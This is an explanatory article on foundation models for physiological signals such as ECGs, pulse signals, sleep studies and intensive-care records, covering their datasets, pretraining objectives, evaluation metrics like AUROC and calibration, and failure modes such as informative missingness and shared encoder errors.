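# Foundation models for ECG, intensive-care and other physiological signals, and their safety

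## The signals, the clinical tasks and the idea of a reusable model

Foundation models for physiological signals are neural networks that researchers train once on a very large store of recordings and then reuse for many clinical tasks. The recordings include electrocardiograms, brain waves, overnight sleep studies and intensive-care charts. Most of the learning happens before anyone has chosen a task, whereas the older practice was to build one program for each job. Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues (2026), in *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence*, trace that older practice from classifiers that used hand-measured quantities, such as the width of a wave, to deep networks that learned a single task from the raw signal.

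### The electrocardiogram and other waveforms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from the skin. For a standard ECG, a technician attaches ten electrodes, four to the limbs and six across the chest. The machine combines their voltages into 12 traces called leads, each a voltage difference in a different direction through the body. *Wavelet Decomposition-Based Genomic Analysis of the Human Electrocardiogram* defines lead I as the voltage at the left arm minus that at the right arm, and lead II as the left leg minus the right arm. Lead III, the left leg minus the left arm, equals lead II minus lead I, so the leads partly duplicate one another. A routine ECG lasts ten seconds. At the common rate of 500 samples a second, that makes 5,000 numbers per lead, or 60,000 in total.

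Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of deflections, which cardiologists label with letters. They reflect depolarisation, the electrical discharge that sets off the contraction of heart muscle, and repolarisation, the recovery afterwards. The table below draws on StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians, and on the review by Stracina, Ronzhina and colleagues (2022), *Golden Standard or Obsolete Method?*

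| Part of the trace | What happens in the heart | Normal finding | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | The atria (upper chambers) depolarise | One before each QRS complex | No P waves and an irregular beat: atrial fibrillation |
| PR interval | The signal travels from the atria to the ventricles (lower chambers) | 120–200 ms | Longer: a delay in conduction |
| QRS complex | The ventricles depolarise | Usually 60–100 ms | Over 120 ms: a block in one of the conducting branches |
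| ST segment | The ventricles stay depolarised | Level with the baseline | Raised in neighbouring leads: possible infarction (heart attack) |
| T wave | The ventricles repolarise | Usually upright where the R peak is tall | Inverted or very tall: poor blood supply, salt imbalance and much else |
| QT interval | The full electrical cycle of the ventricles | Under about 400–440 ms | Longer: risk of dangerous rhythms |

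Three other recordings come up often. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) comes from a light sensor in a smartwatch or hospital finger clip. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, where it absorbs some of the light. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Its voltages are far smaller than the heart's, and a blink can obscure them. A sleep study, or polysomnogram, records EEG, ECG, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing and blood oxygen together overnight. A technician then assigns each 30-second stretch to a stage of sleep.

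### The intensive-care record

All of these waveforms arrive at a steady rate, but the record of an intensive-care stay is closer to a spreadsheet with most of its cells blank. The rows are hours, and the columns are vital signs, laboratory values and treatments. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a model that forecasts the course of intensive-care patients, used 41 columns for physiology and 120 for treatments such as drugs, fluids and ventilator settings. In 400 stays at US hospitals, the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in 4%. A bedside monitor measures heart rate continuously, while creatinine is measured only when somebody decides to take a blood sample.

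Intensive-care records have large gaps. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) uses public records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems, in which 25 of the 26 laboratory variables are missing from more than 90% of patient-hours. Researchers can fill in the missing values, often with the last known value, or store only the measurements that exist, each as a triplet of time, variable and value. In *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024), Burger, Sergeev and colleagues prepared their data both ways.

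Neither format solves the deeper problem that the blanks are not random. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Hospitals also draw blood by routine, often early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round. What staff measure, and when, therefore depends on how ill the patient seems and on local practice. Researchers call this informative missingness. It also occurs outside intensive care. Among 297,861 people in *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), albumin values were missing for 32.1% of those who later lost physical function and for 51.4% of those who did not.

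Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how such hospital processes affect prediction across 272 kinds of laboratory test, in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day at which a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than its result does. The review also describes a 24-hour cycle in the blood glucose of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to staff sampling sicker patients more often.

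A model can predict more accurately by using the pattern of missing measurements, but some of what it learns is the habits of one hospital's staff. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that data on how a patient's physiology changed over time consistently improved predictions of death across institutions and recording systems, while adding the pattern of measurements helped less reliably.

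### What clinicians want from the signals

The most familiar task is to detect on an ECG what a cardiologist could also see. This includes abnormal rhythms such as atrial fibrillation, conduction problems such as a long PR interval or a wide QRS complex, and infarction, where the leads with a raised ST segment also indicate which artery is blocked. Expert readers are scarce, so a model can help more patients get their ECGs read, and sooner. A cardiologist can check the model's answer against the same trace.

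A cardiologist cannot make that check when a model infers something that no one can see on the trace, such as weak pumping of the left ventricle. Doctors normally diagnose this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound film of the heart, so researchers pair old ECGs with the same patients' echocardiogram findings and train a model to predict the findings from the ECG. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) attempts this for 13 outputs from one lead, the kind of signal a wearable device can record. Success varies considerably by finding. In the tests of *EchoBridge* (2026), an existing model called ECG-CLIP scored from 0.64 on the hardest finding in one dataset to 0.82 on the easiest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers have also trained networks to estimate a patient's age from the ECG, or to predict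 a disease years before a doctor diagnoses it.

In intensive care, the main task is to forecast deterioration early enough to act. Burger and colleagues' tasks include predicting circulatory failure within 8 hours, respiratory failure within 24 and kidney failure within 48. Li and colleagues test predictions of hypotension (low blood pressure), acute kidney injury, low blood oxygen and death in the unit. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is another common target. Informative missingness affects the labels here as well as the inputs. Li and colleagues define kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, so an injury can go unrecorded if nobody draws blood.

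### Five public datasets

Hospitals rarely share patient records, and much of the research rests on a handful of collections that do allow outside use:

- *MIMIC-IV*, from Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), holds 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022.
- *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (2023) adds about 800,000 ten-second, 12-lead ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients in the same database.
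- The *eICU Collaborative Research Database*, or eICU, covers more than 200,000 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015.
- HiRID covers almost 34,000 admissions to an intensive-care department in Bern, Switzerland, with an entry as often as every two minutes.
- *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, holds 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients, with diagnoses by up to two cardiologists.

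The Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, is also one of the two sources of the sepsis records above. Good results on all three collections may still partly reflect one hospital's machines and routines.

### One encoder, many tasks

The tasks differ, but they use the same few kinds of recording, which is the argument for a reusable model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Training on broad data is practical because most of it needs no labels. In self-supervised pretraining, the target comes from the data itself. For example, software hides a stretch of an ECG and the network learns to fill it in. PTB-XL has 21,799 annotated recordings, whereas the models ECG-FM and HuBERT-ECG learned from 1.5 million and 9.1 million ECGs respectively,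 according to *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026).

After pretraining, researchers keep the encoder, which turns a signal into a representation (or embedding), a list of numbers that describes the signal. The encoder in *LEAP-LLM* (2026) turns each ECG into 512 numbers. To find out what information those numbers contained, the researchers froze the encoder, meaning that they stopped changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They then took 600 examinations from each of seven diagnostic classes in CODE-15%, a collection not used in pretraining, and trained a linear probe on 3,360 of the 4,200 examinations.

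A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. For each class, it multiplies each of the 512 numbers in a representation *z* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, giving the score *w·z + b*. Seven classes need about 3,600 adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a typical encoder contains. If such a small classifier does well, the encoder must already have made the classes easy to separate. On the remaining 840 examinations, the probe's average performance score was 0.991, on the same scale as before. The test was fairly easy, though, because each ECG had only one diagnosis and the researchers split the data by examination rather than by patient, so recordings from one person could appear in both the training and test sets.

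Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights, using labelled data for one task or hospital. A small labelled set can overwrite what the model learned from a huge unlabelled one. To limit this, *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison on 26 clinical tasks, trains the new classifier at the full learning rate, the layers beneath it at a tenth of that rate and the layers nearest the signal at a hundredth. A middle option is to freeze the encoder and train a somewhat larger component on top of it. *IECG* (2026) keeps its encoder frozen to preserve the model's ability to mark which stretches of the signal matter for an abnormality.

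Zero-shot use means using a model on a new task or at a new hospital without further training. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) takes models trained on one intensive-care database and tests them on another, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on the second database. The difference between the results measures how much the local data add.

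### AUROC and calibration

The 0-to-1 scale in the examples above is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model scores five patients for the risk of kidney injury. The two who later develop it have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one positive and one negative case. The patient at 0.9 ranks above all three negatives, and the patient at 0.4 ranks above two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

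The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by 100 leaves it at 0.83, although the forecast for the patient at greatest risk is now 0.9%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a forecast of 20% have the event. A good ranking is enough for a nurse deciding which ten patients to visit first, but a doctor weighing a risk of death against the side effects of a drug needs accurate probabilities.

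A model can rank patients well by risk but estimate the risk itself badly. For death in the unit within 48 hours, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.798 across 11,498 stays, which is a respectable ranking. But the average forecast was 0.23%, while the observed rate was 2.6%, so the forecasts implied about 26 deaths where there were about 300. Part of the shortfall arises because the model counts a death only if a certain vital-sign threshold was not crossed first, but anyone who read the output as a plain risk of death would still underestimate that risk by a factor of eleven.

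### Shared encoders and shared errors

When several clinical tools reuse one encoder, its defects can affect all of them. If an encoder loses faint P waves in recordings from one make of ECG machine, a hospital's rhythm detector, screen for weak pumping and predictor of future disease could all work from the same defective representation of the same patients. No probe can recover information that the encoder has discarded, and agreement among the three tools would be falsely reassuring because their errors have the same source. Bommasani and colleagues warned that adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model, a warning quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025), and that they may all fail in the same way. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports some evidence of a related effect, in which sharing training data appeared to make separate systems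 fail the same people more often, although its experiments did not involve physiological signals. Repairing a flaw in the encoder can also benefit every tool that depends on it, which is a good reason to examine the representation directly, with methods such as sparse autoencoders that break it into smaller parts.

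## Pretraining a model on ECG and other waveforms

Most of the defects that tools inherit from an encoder arise while researchers are building it, when they choose how to segment and rescale the signal, whose recordings to use, and what task the network must solve during pretraining. The cardiac sensing foundation model (CSFM) is a good example. In *Cardiac health assessment across scenarios and devices using a multimodal foundation model*, Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained it on ECGs, PPGs and text reports from about 1.7 million people.

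### From voltages to tokens

CSFM is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of items called tokens, each in the form of a list of numbers. In a language model the tokens are pieces of words. A heart signal has no words, so the engineers cut it into short stretches of equal length, called patches. Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, a study of what CSFM represents internally, give the settings for a ten-second, 12-lead ECG:

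1. Resample the recording to 250 values a second, which leaves 2,500 per lead.
2. Clean each lead and normalise it: subtract the lead's average and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Cut each lead into patches of 25 values, or 100 milliseconds. Twelve leads with 100 patches each make 1,200 tokens.
4. Multiply the 25 values in each patch by a learned matrix to get 768 numbers.
5. Add two more learned lists of 768 numbers, one that marks the lead and one that marks the position in time.

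The version that Duan and colleagues studied then passes the tokens through six layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted mixture of information from the others. A patch that began as 25 voltages ends as 768 numbers that describe those voltages in the context of the whole recording. The output is therefore about 30 times as large as the input, so for most tasks Gu and colleagues use only the 768 numbers from an extra summary token, which gathers information from all the others.

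Step 5 gives CSFM much of its flexibility. Because each token is labeled with its lead, the same encoder can accept twelve leads, six or one, and it treats PPG as a thirteenth channel. Many older networks have a first layer built for twelve leads, which engineers have to replace before the network can process smartwatch data.

The normalisation in step 2 makes recordings from different machines comparable, but it removes the absolute voltage, which cardiologists use. Very tall QRS complexes can indicate thickened heart muscle, and very small ones can indicate fluid around the heart. After normalisation, two leads that differ only in height become identical inputs to CSFM. Normalisation preserves the direction of each wave and the relative sizes of waves within a lead, so an inverted T wave is still inverted.

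Mohan, Ozek and colleagues (2026), in *QECGBERT*, normalised more harshly, one waveform at a time. Their model matched or beat the comparison models on several sets of diagnoses. But on PTB-XL's labels for the form of the trace, its best version had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.85 for the best comparison model. They attribute this weakness to the normalisation, which captures changes in amplitude poorly.

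The choice of recordings also matters. A Brazilian telehealth network supplied CSFM with one ECG each from 1,558,748 people. MIMIC-IV-ECG added 787,677 ECGs from a Boston hospital, and bedside monitors in that hospital's intensive-care units added 270,562 segments from only 7,425 people. Brazilians make up 90% of the patients, but Gu and colleagues filled each training batch by sampling uniformly from the different datasets. If that means each dataset contributed equally, about two-thirds of the samples used in training came from the Boston hospital, and the average intensive-care patient had some 200 times the weight of the average Brazilian patient. One reason to favour the intensive-care patients is that they supplied all of the PPG.

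### Reconstructing what is missing

CSFM's pretraining task is masked reconstruction. Software removes a random 75% of the signal tokens, which leaves about 300 of the 1,200, and the encoder processes only those. A second, smaller network called the decoder receives the results, with blank placeholders where the missing patches belong, and tries to fill in the voltages. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared error on the missing patches alone:

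L = ‖S − Ŝ‖²

Here S is the true values and Ŝ is the decoder's predictions. The network has to infer the rhythm from the visible beats to place a missing QRS complex correctly, and it has to combine the shapes of other beats and other leads to reproduce the complex's shape. If a recording comes with a report, software also removes half of the report's word pieces. The loss for each removed piece is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the decoder assigned to the correct piece. The researchers discard the decoder after pretraining.

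ST-MEM, an earlier ECG model, learns in much the same way. It also accounts for the overlap between leads, because any two of the six limb leads determine the other four. If 75% of patches are removed at random, a missing limb-lead patch has at least two visible counterparts from the same instant about 37% of the time. The network can then reconstruct the missing patch with little knowledge of the heart, although normalisation means it must first infer the scaling. ST-MEM's decoder therefore reconstructs each lead separately, without direct access to the others.

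Squared error also gives more weight to large deflections. A P wave is typically around a tenth as tall as the R peak, so omitting it entirely adds about a hundredth as much error per sample as omitting the peak. Yet the absence of P waves is one of the two main signs of atrial fibrillation. Predicting any regular signal also lowers the loss, even if the signal isn't physiological. Hum from mains electricity is extremely easy to continue across a gap. Unless a filter removes it first, training encourages the encoder to represent the hum, which carries a clue to where the recording was made.

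Irregular events cause the opposite problem. If the visible beats don't indicate when the next one will come, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is a blurred average of all the possibilities.

### Predicting a description of the missing part

One way to address these problems is to predict a representation of each missing patch instead of its voltages. ECG-JEPA does this with a joint-embedding predictive architecture. One encoder receives only the visible patches, while a second, the target encoder, receives the complete recording and produces a representation of every patch. A small network then predicts the target encoder's output *r* at the missing positions, and the loss is the distance between *r* and the prediction *r̂*.

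With this design, both encoders could give every patch the same representation, which would make the predictions perfect and the model useless. To guard against this collapse, the designers set the target encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights instead of training them on the loss.

A network that predicts a learned representation of the signal, rather than the signal itself, can ignore muscle noise and other unpredictable detail. It can represent "an irregular rhythm" without reproducing the exact position of each beat. The risk is that the network in effect sets its own training targets. If the target encoder doesn't capture faint P waves, the loss won't account for them, and more data won't necessarily fix this.

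HuBERT-ECG takes its method from HuBERT, a speech model. Before training, software sorts short stretches of signal into clusters by their measured properties. The network then learns to predict which cluster each missing stretch belongs to, using the same −log *p* loss that CSFM uses for words. After some training, the researchers can sort the stretches again by the network's representations, which should give better clusters, and repeat the training.

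QECGBERT uses a related scheme. Its software divides each beat into five parts: the P wave, the stretch up to the QRS complex, the QRS complex, the ST segment and the T wave. For each part, a small network turns all 12 leads into a list of numbers *z* and replaces it with the nearest of 48 learned prototypes, the *e(k)* for which ‖*z* − *e(k)*‖ is smallest. Each heartbeat becomes a sequence of five prototypes, or codes. Mohan and colleagues selected 15% of the codes as targets and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest.

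Forty-eight prototypes cannot cover every clinically important variation in a T wave. When Mohan and colleagues gave the model extra measurements of each waveform alongside its code, the AUROC on a test with nine diagnoses rose from 0.87 to 0.93. The scheme also depends on software that locates the P wave in every beat, but there are no P waves in atrial fibrillation.

### Learning which recordings belong together

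Contrastive learning involves no filling of gaps. The researchers choose pairs of recordings that should have similar representations, known as positive pairs, and the network learns to pick out each recording's partner from a batch. The usual loss is called InfoNCE. For recording *i* with partner *j* it is:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

The function *s* is the cosine similarity of two representations, which runs from −1 to 1. The sum in the denominator covers every other recording *k* in the batch, including the partner. The constant *τ*, called the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity counts.

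*PACE-ECG* (Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 64 ECGs and a temperature of 0.3. The model therefore has to distinguish each ECG's one partner from 62 other recordings. If all the similarities are equal, the loss is log 63, or about 4.1. If the partner's similarity is 0.9 and all the others are zero, the loss falls to 1.4. Training can reduce it further by making the other 62 similarities negative.

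The network learns to keep what the two members of a pair share and to discard what differs. In the simplest version, the pair is two copies of one ECG, altered in ways the researchers choose. If they add noise, the encoder learns to ignore noise. Shifting the copies in time leaves the PR interval intact, but makes the encoder less likely to record where in the ten seconds an abnormal beat occurred. Cropping is riskier because the abnormal beat may appear in only one of the two crops, and the encoder is then trained to overlook it. Randomly rescaling the signal's amplitude, like normalisation, weakens information about voltage.

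Cavarra and colleagues instead paired different ECGs taken from the same patient within 60 days of each other. This gave about 1.18 million pairs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, with a cap of 200 per patient so that frequent visitors would not dominate. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same data, network and additional tasks, but paired altered copies of the same ECG. They then froze both encoders and used them to predict heart failure after a heart attack. Same-patient pairs raised the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.779 on an outside dataset from Boston, and from 0.720 to 0.787 on one from Atlanta.

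It is less clear what the encoder learned from those pairs. The easiest way to match two ECGs from one person is to recognise either the person, for example from the position of the heart in the chest, or the ward's ECG machine. Cavarra and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs may preserve identity, demographic traits and the characteristics of the equipment, and that their tests cannot separate these from useful physiology. The encoder had never seen the patients in the outside datasets, so remembering individual patients cannot explain its results there. But age and sex help both to tell people apart and to predict heart failure, so some of the gain could come from estimating age better.

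Sixty days is also long enough for an ECG to change after a heart attack. A raised ST segment on the first day may have disappeared by the next recording, yet the loss trains the encoder to give both recordings the same representation. This could harm a detector of acute infarction, though it might not affect a screening tool for long-term risk. Cavarra and colleagues partly counteract the problem with two supervised tasks, in which the encoder predicts seven waveform measurements and two rhythm abnormalities taken from the ECG reports. They did not try any other window.

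Contrastive training can also use medical information when comparing a recording with others in the batch. *CLEF* (Shu, Charlton and colleagues, 2025) weights those comparisons by a clinical risk score, so that the loss does more to separate patients whose risks differ. Other researchers combine objectives. *ECG-FM* (2025) uses both masked reconstruction and contrastive learning. In *HEART*, Song, Jang and colleagues (2026) do the same with about 1.29 million ECGs and give the contrastive loss a weight of 0.1. They reason that reconstruction preserves the local shape of the waves while the contrastive loss separates whole recordings. The best objective depends on the task and on how much labelled data is available.

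### Learning from diagnoses and reports

Hospitals have already attached a diagnosis to millions of ECGs, and some researchers see no reason to ignore them. Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, trained ECGFounder on 10,771,552 ECGs from 1,818,247 people, with cardiologists' annotations in 150 categories. This is ordinary supervised learning on a huge scale. For each category the standard loss is:

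−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the annotation includes the diagnosis and 0 if it does not, and *p* is the model's probability. This loss directly trains the encoder to detect what cardiologists look for. It does little to make the encoder preserve anything else, such as a faint sign of a disease that will appear in five years, unless that sign also helps predict one of the 150 categories. Some zeros are also ambiguous. A cardiologist reading the ECG of a patient with an infarction may not note a slightly long PR interval, and a naive version of this loss would teach the model that the interval was normal.

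Written reports hold more detail than a list of categories. The usual way to train on them comes from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures to captions. One encoder processes the ECG and another processes the text, and an InfoNCE loss in both directions trains them to match each ECG to its report and each report to its ECG. The trained model can also do zero-shot classification, in which a user types the name of a condition and the model measures how close the ECG's embedding is to the embedding of that text.

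Scripps Research in California built one such model, ECG-CLIP, and published it in the Lancet Digital Health on September 1, 2026. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *New AI ECG Model Detects Acute MI With Fewer Labeled Examples* (2026), it was trained on over 1.7 million ECGs from more than 540,000 people, paired with clinicians' notes. Its advantage over models trained on ECGs without notes was clearest when labels were scarce, with as few as ten positive examples of a disease, and generally disappeared as the number of labels grew. This would make sense if the notes mainly teach the model concepts that it could also learn from a larger labelled set.

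In *CardioLoom*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used reports to guide pretraining on about 2.78 million ECGs. *From Token to Rhythm* (2025) describes a finer matching method that pairs individual heartbeats with sentences, as well as whole recordings with whole reports. The model also learns to write captions for short stretches of the waveform.

Matching ECGs to reports also has a weakness, because a large share of the reports contain little more than "sinus rhythm, normal ECG". If two patients with that report are in the same batch, the standard loss treats each one's report as wrong for the other, although the texts are identical. The encoder can reduce that loss only by finding some difference between the two normal ECGs, and it may rely on the patient's identity or the recording equipment.

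The text that CSFM received with MIMIC-IV-ECG came from software inside the ECG machines. Such software makes mistakes, and a network trained to reproduce its output learns the consistent ones. A later test may miss this if its labels come from the same software, because the model and the labels will share the same errors. Cardiologists wrote the reports used with CSFM's intensive-care recordings, but they were describing different ECGs. Gu and colleagues attached any report from within a week of the recording, which they call a "weak match". A patient whose atrial fibrillation stopped on Tuesday could therefore have a normal trace from Thursday paired with a report of fibrillation.

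### Sleep studies and pulse signals

SleepFM was trained on about 585,000 hours of sleep studies, which record signals from several organs through a whole night. This is roughly 80 times as much signal as CSFM's 2.6 million ten-second segments. Because the signals are recorded simultaneously, the data already contain positive pairs. SleepFM represents each kind of signal separately. Its contrastive loss then pulls the representation of one signal towards the average of the others from the same moment, and away from representations from other moments and other sleepers.

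This works because the organs react together. When a sleeper briefly wakes after a pause in breathing, the brain waves, pulse and muscle tone all change. Events that appear in only one signal are less useful for the training objective. For example, an abnormal EEG spike that doesn't affect the heart or lungs is little help in identifying the matching ECG, so the encoder may discard it, even though a neurologist would want to know about it.

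The other difficulty is length. In standard attention every token interacts with every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Eight hours of a single lead, cut into 100-millisecond patches, would make 288,000 tokens, and attention would take over 50,000 times as much computation as for CSFM's 1,200. Designers can use longer patches, process the recording in pieces, or replace attention. The ECG model xECG, from the Medical University of Innsbruck, uses a different architecture whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the signal, according to idw's *Innsbruck Research Team Develops High-Performance AI Model for Analyzing Electrocardiograms* (2026). The Innsbruck team mentions analysing overnight recordings to diagnose sleep apnoea as a use.

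A PPG has a simpler shape than an ECG, with one smooth pulse per beat and no P wave or QRS complex. It carries more information about the blood vessels and less about electrical conduction, and wrist movement can obscure it. One version of PaPaGei, a 2025 model for PPG alone, adapts contrastive learning to these properties. It treats two stretches of signal as a positive pair if their pulses have a similar shape, even if they come from different people, which removes the direct reward for recognising the patient.

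CSFM can use PPG and ECG together, which reveals a delay that neither signal shows alone, between the heart's electrical discharge and the pulse's arrival at the finger. The delay is a fraction of a second and tends to shorten as blood pressure rises. Gu and colleagues tested blood pressure estimates on VitalDB, a South Korean dataset, after calibrating them to individual patients. The largest CSFM's average error in systolic pressure was 9.1 mmHg from PPG alone, 6.4 from one ECG lead and 4.4 from both. A contrastive method that shifted the two signals in time independently would train the encoder to ignore the delay between them.

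CSFM's good results on bedside signals may not hold on wearable devices, because all of its PPG data came from intensive-care monitors, and intensive-care patients mostly lie still. On SimBand, a small set of PPG recordings from a wearable device, CSFM's best version had an average F1 score of 0.398 across four classes, compared with 0.357 for the best network trained from scratch. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) The 95% confidence interval for CSFM's score was 0.279 to 0.516, so the test is too small to show that pretraining helped.

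## Pretraining a model on intensive-care records

CSFM and the other waveform models begin by cutting a signal into equal pieces. Intensive-care charts can't be divided this way because their entries are irregular. Filling the gaps with the last known value makes a chart regular, but it also makes reconstruction too easy to be a useful training task. Creatinine changed in only 4% of the hours that Li and colleagues examined, so a network could reconstruct a hidden creatinine value correctly 96% of the time by copying the previous hour's value, while learning almost nothing about kidney function.

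One remedy is to score the network only where somebody took a measurement. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, give their network the first part of a stay and train it to forecast the rest. For each stay the loss is:

L = ‖M ⊙ (X̂ − X)‖²

X contains the true values, X̂ contains the forecasts, and M is a grid with a 1 for every measured cell and a 0 for every blank. The symbol ⊙ multiplies cell by cell, so blanks add nothing to the loss. This removes the reward for copying filled-in values. Informative missingness remains, because the network learns to predict creatinine only from patients whose doctors chose to order the test.

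Treatment complicates pretraining because it changes the vital signs the model learns from. If a patient's blood pressure stays level for six hours, the patient may be stable, or a nurse may have been raising the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, every half hour. A model that forecasts the next reading therefore learns the combined behaviour of the patient and the staff. At a hospital where doctors start the drug sooner, the same illness produces a different record. Leaving drug records out of the training data doesn't help, because the drugs' effects remain in the vital signs. Including them introduces confounding by indication, in which a helpful drug can look harmful because sicker patients receive more of it.

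### Making databases comparable

Most public intensive-care databases are small by the standards of machine learning, so researchers combine them. They first have to make each column mean the same thing in every database. A creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL at one hospital may be recorded as 88 µmol/L at another, and a ventilator's oxygen setting may appear as 40 or as 0.4. A network trained on the raw numbers would mostly learn to identify which hospital a record came from.

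Burger and colleagues built their 2024 dataset on ricu, a software package that defines each clinical quantity once, as a "concept", and maps the matching columns of every database to it. The dataset combines nine databases from the US, Europe and China. It has over 600,000 stays and nearly a billion data points, up from about 400,000 stays and roughly 400 million data points in earlier collections. A model has to cope with different settings and ages, since one database comes from an emergency department and another covers children with an average age under one year, for whom a heart rate of 130 can be normal.

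Drugs were harder to harmonise than measurements. Earlier efforts had omitted them or recorded only whether a patient received a drug. Burger and colleagues kept the rate of administration for the core drugs and grouped others into broader treatments, so that hospitals that prefer different drugs would fill the same column. They also mention earlier work in which adding medication data made predictions worse, for reasons nobody had properly investigated. One plausible reason is that drug data reveal a lot about local prescribing habits.

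The hospitals' data still differed after harmonisation. When Burger and colleagues plotted the processed data on a two-dimensional map, the points clustered by hospital. In a similar map by Jagd and colleagues, three US databases largely overlapped, yet models trained on one still transferred poorly to another. Overlap on such a map is therefore weak evidence that a model will transfer well.

### A grid or a list of events

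Once the columns match, engineers can present a stay to the network as an hourly grid. They usually add a mask, a second grid that marks which values were actually measured, so that the network can distinguish a new result from one carried forward from the day before. ICare-DT, for example, has a mask for its physiological columns. The Bi-Axial Transformer, which Jagd and colleagues used, applies attention across both the hours and the variables in the grid and explicitly accounts for missing values.

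A grid with one row per time step and one column per variable is convenient, but it obscures changes shorter than the time step. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers within 40 minutes, an hourly value may barely show it. The designers must also decide in advance which variables to include.

The alternative is to represent each stay as a list of events. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) turned every chart entry into a token that combines the variable, value, unit and time. They pretrained the model on 57,726 stays in MIMIC-IV, with 951 kinds of event and an average of 1,795 events per stay. Full attention over such long sequences takes a lot of computation, so PULSE-ICU uses a form of attention that mostly links each token to its neighbours.

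During pretraining, software hides 30% of the drug, chart and procedure entries, and the network predicts what each one was. It also predicts the values of a further 5%. Its precision in identifying hidden entries was 81% for chart entries, 53% for drugs and 47% for procedures. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the task is learning the ward's schedule, because nurses chart vital signs at set times, whereas a new drug follows from a decision that may not be in the record yet.

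Jang and colleagues then removed the components of the token one at a time. The average AUROC across the clinical tasks fell by 0.012 without units and by 0.005 without times. Without values it fell from 0.872 to 0.841, which was the largest drop but still surprisingly small for a model that no longer has the measured values. It seems that a model can rank patients fairly well from which entries staff made and when, an example of informative missingness. Removing each token's position in the sequence raised the AUROC by 0.008. Many events share a timestamp, so their order is partly arbitrary. All of these comparisons used a single validation fold, and the smaller differences could be noise.

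### Predicting when an event will happen

Doctors want to know whether and how soon a patient's blood pressure will collapse, and they rarely need to know the next entry in the chart. Some researchers therefore pretrain models to predict the time until an event.

The usual mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Divide the future into hours and let *T* be the hour in which the event happens. The hazard *h(k)* is the probability that it happens in hour *k*, given that it has not happened before:

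*h(k)* = P(*T* = *k* | *T* ≥ *k*)

To get through hour *k* without the event, a patient must first get through the previous *k* − 1 hours and then through this one. If *S(k)* is the probability of doing so, then *S(k)* = *S(k − 1)* × (1 − *h(k)*). Since *S(0)* is 1, repeated substitution gives:

*S(k)* = (1 − *h(1)*) × (1 − *h(2)*) × … × (1 − *h(k)*)

Suppose a model predicts hazards of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 for the next three hours. The chance of no event is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 0.903, so the three-hour risk is 9.7%. This is slightly less than the sum of the hazards, 10%, because a patient can have a first event in only one of the hours. The same output gives the risk for one hour (2%) and for two (4.9%), whereas an ordinary classifier would need separate training for each window.

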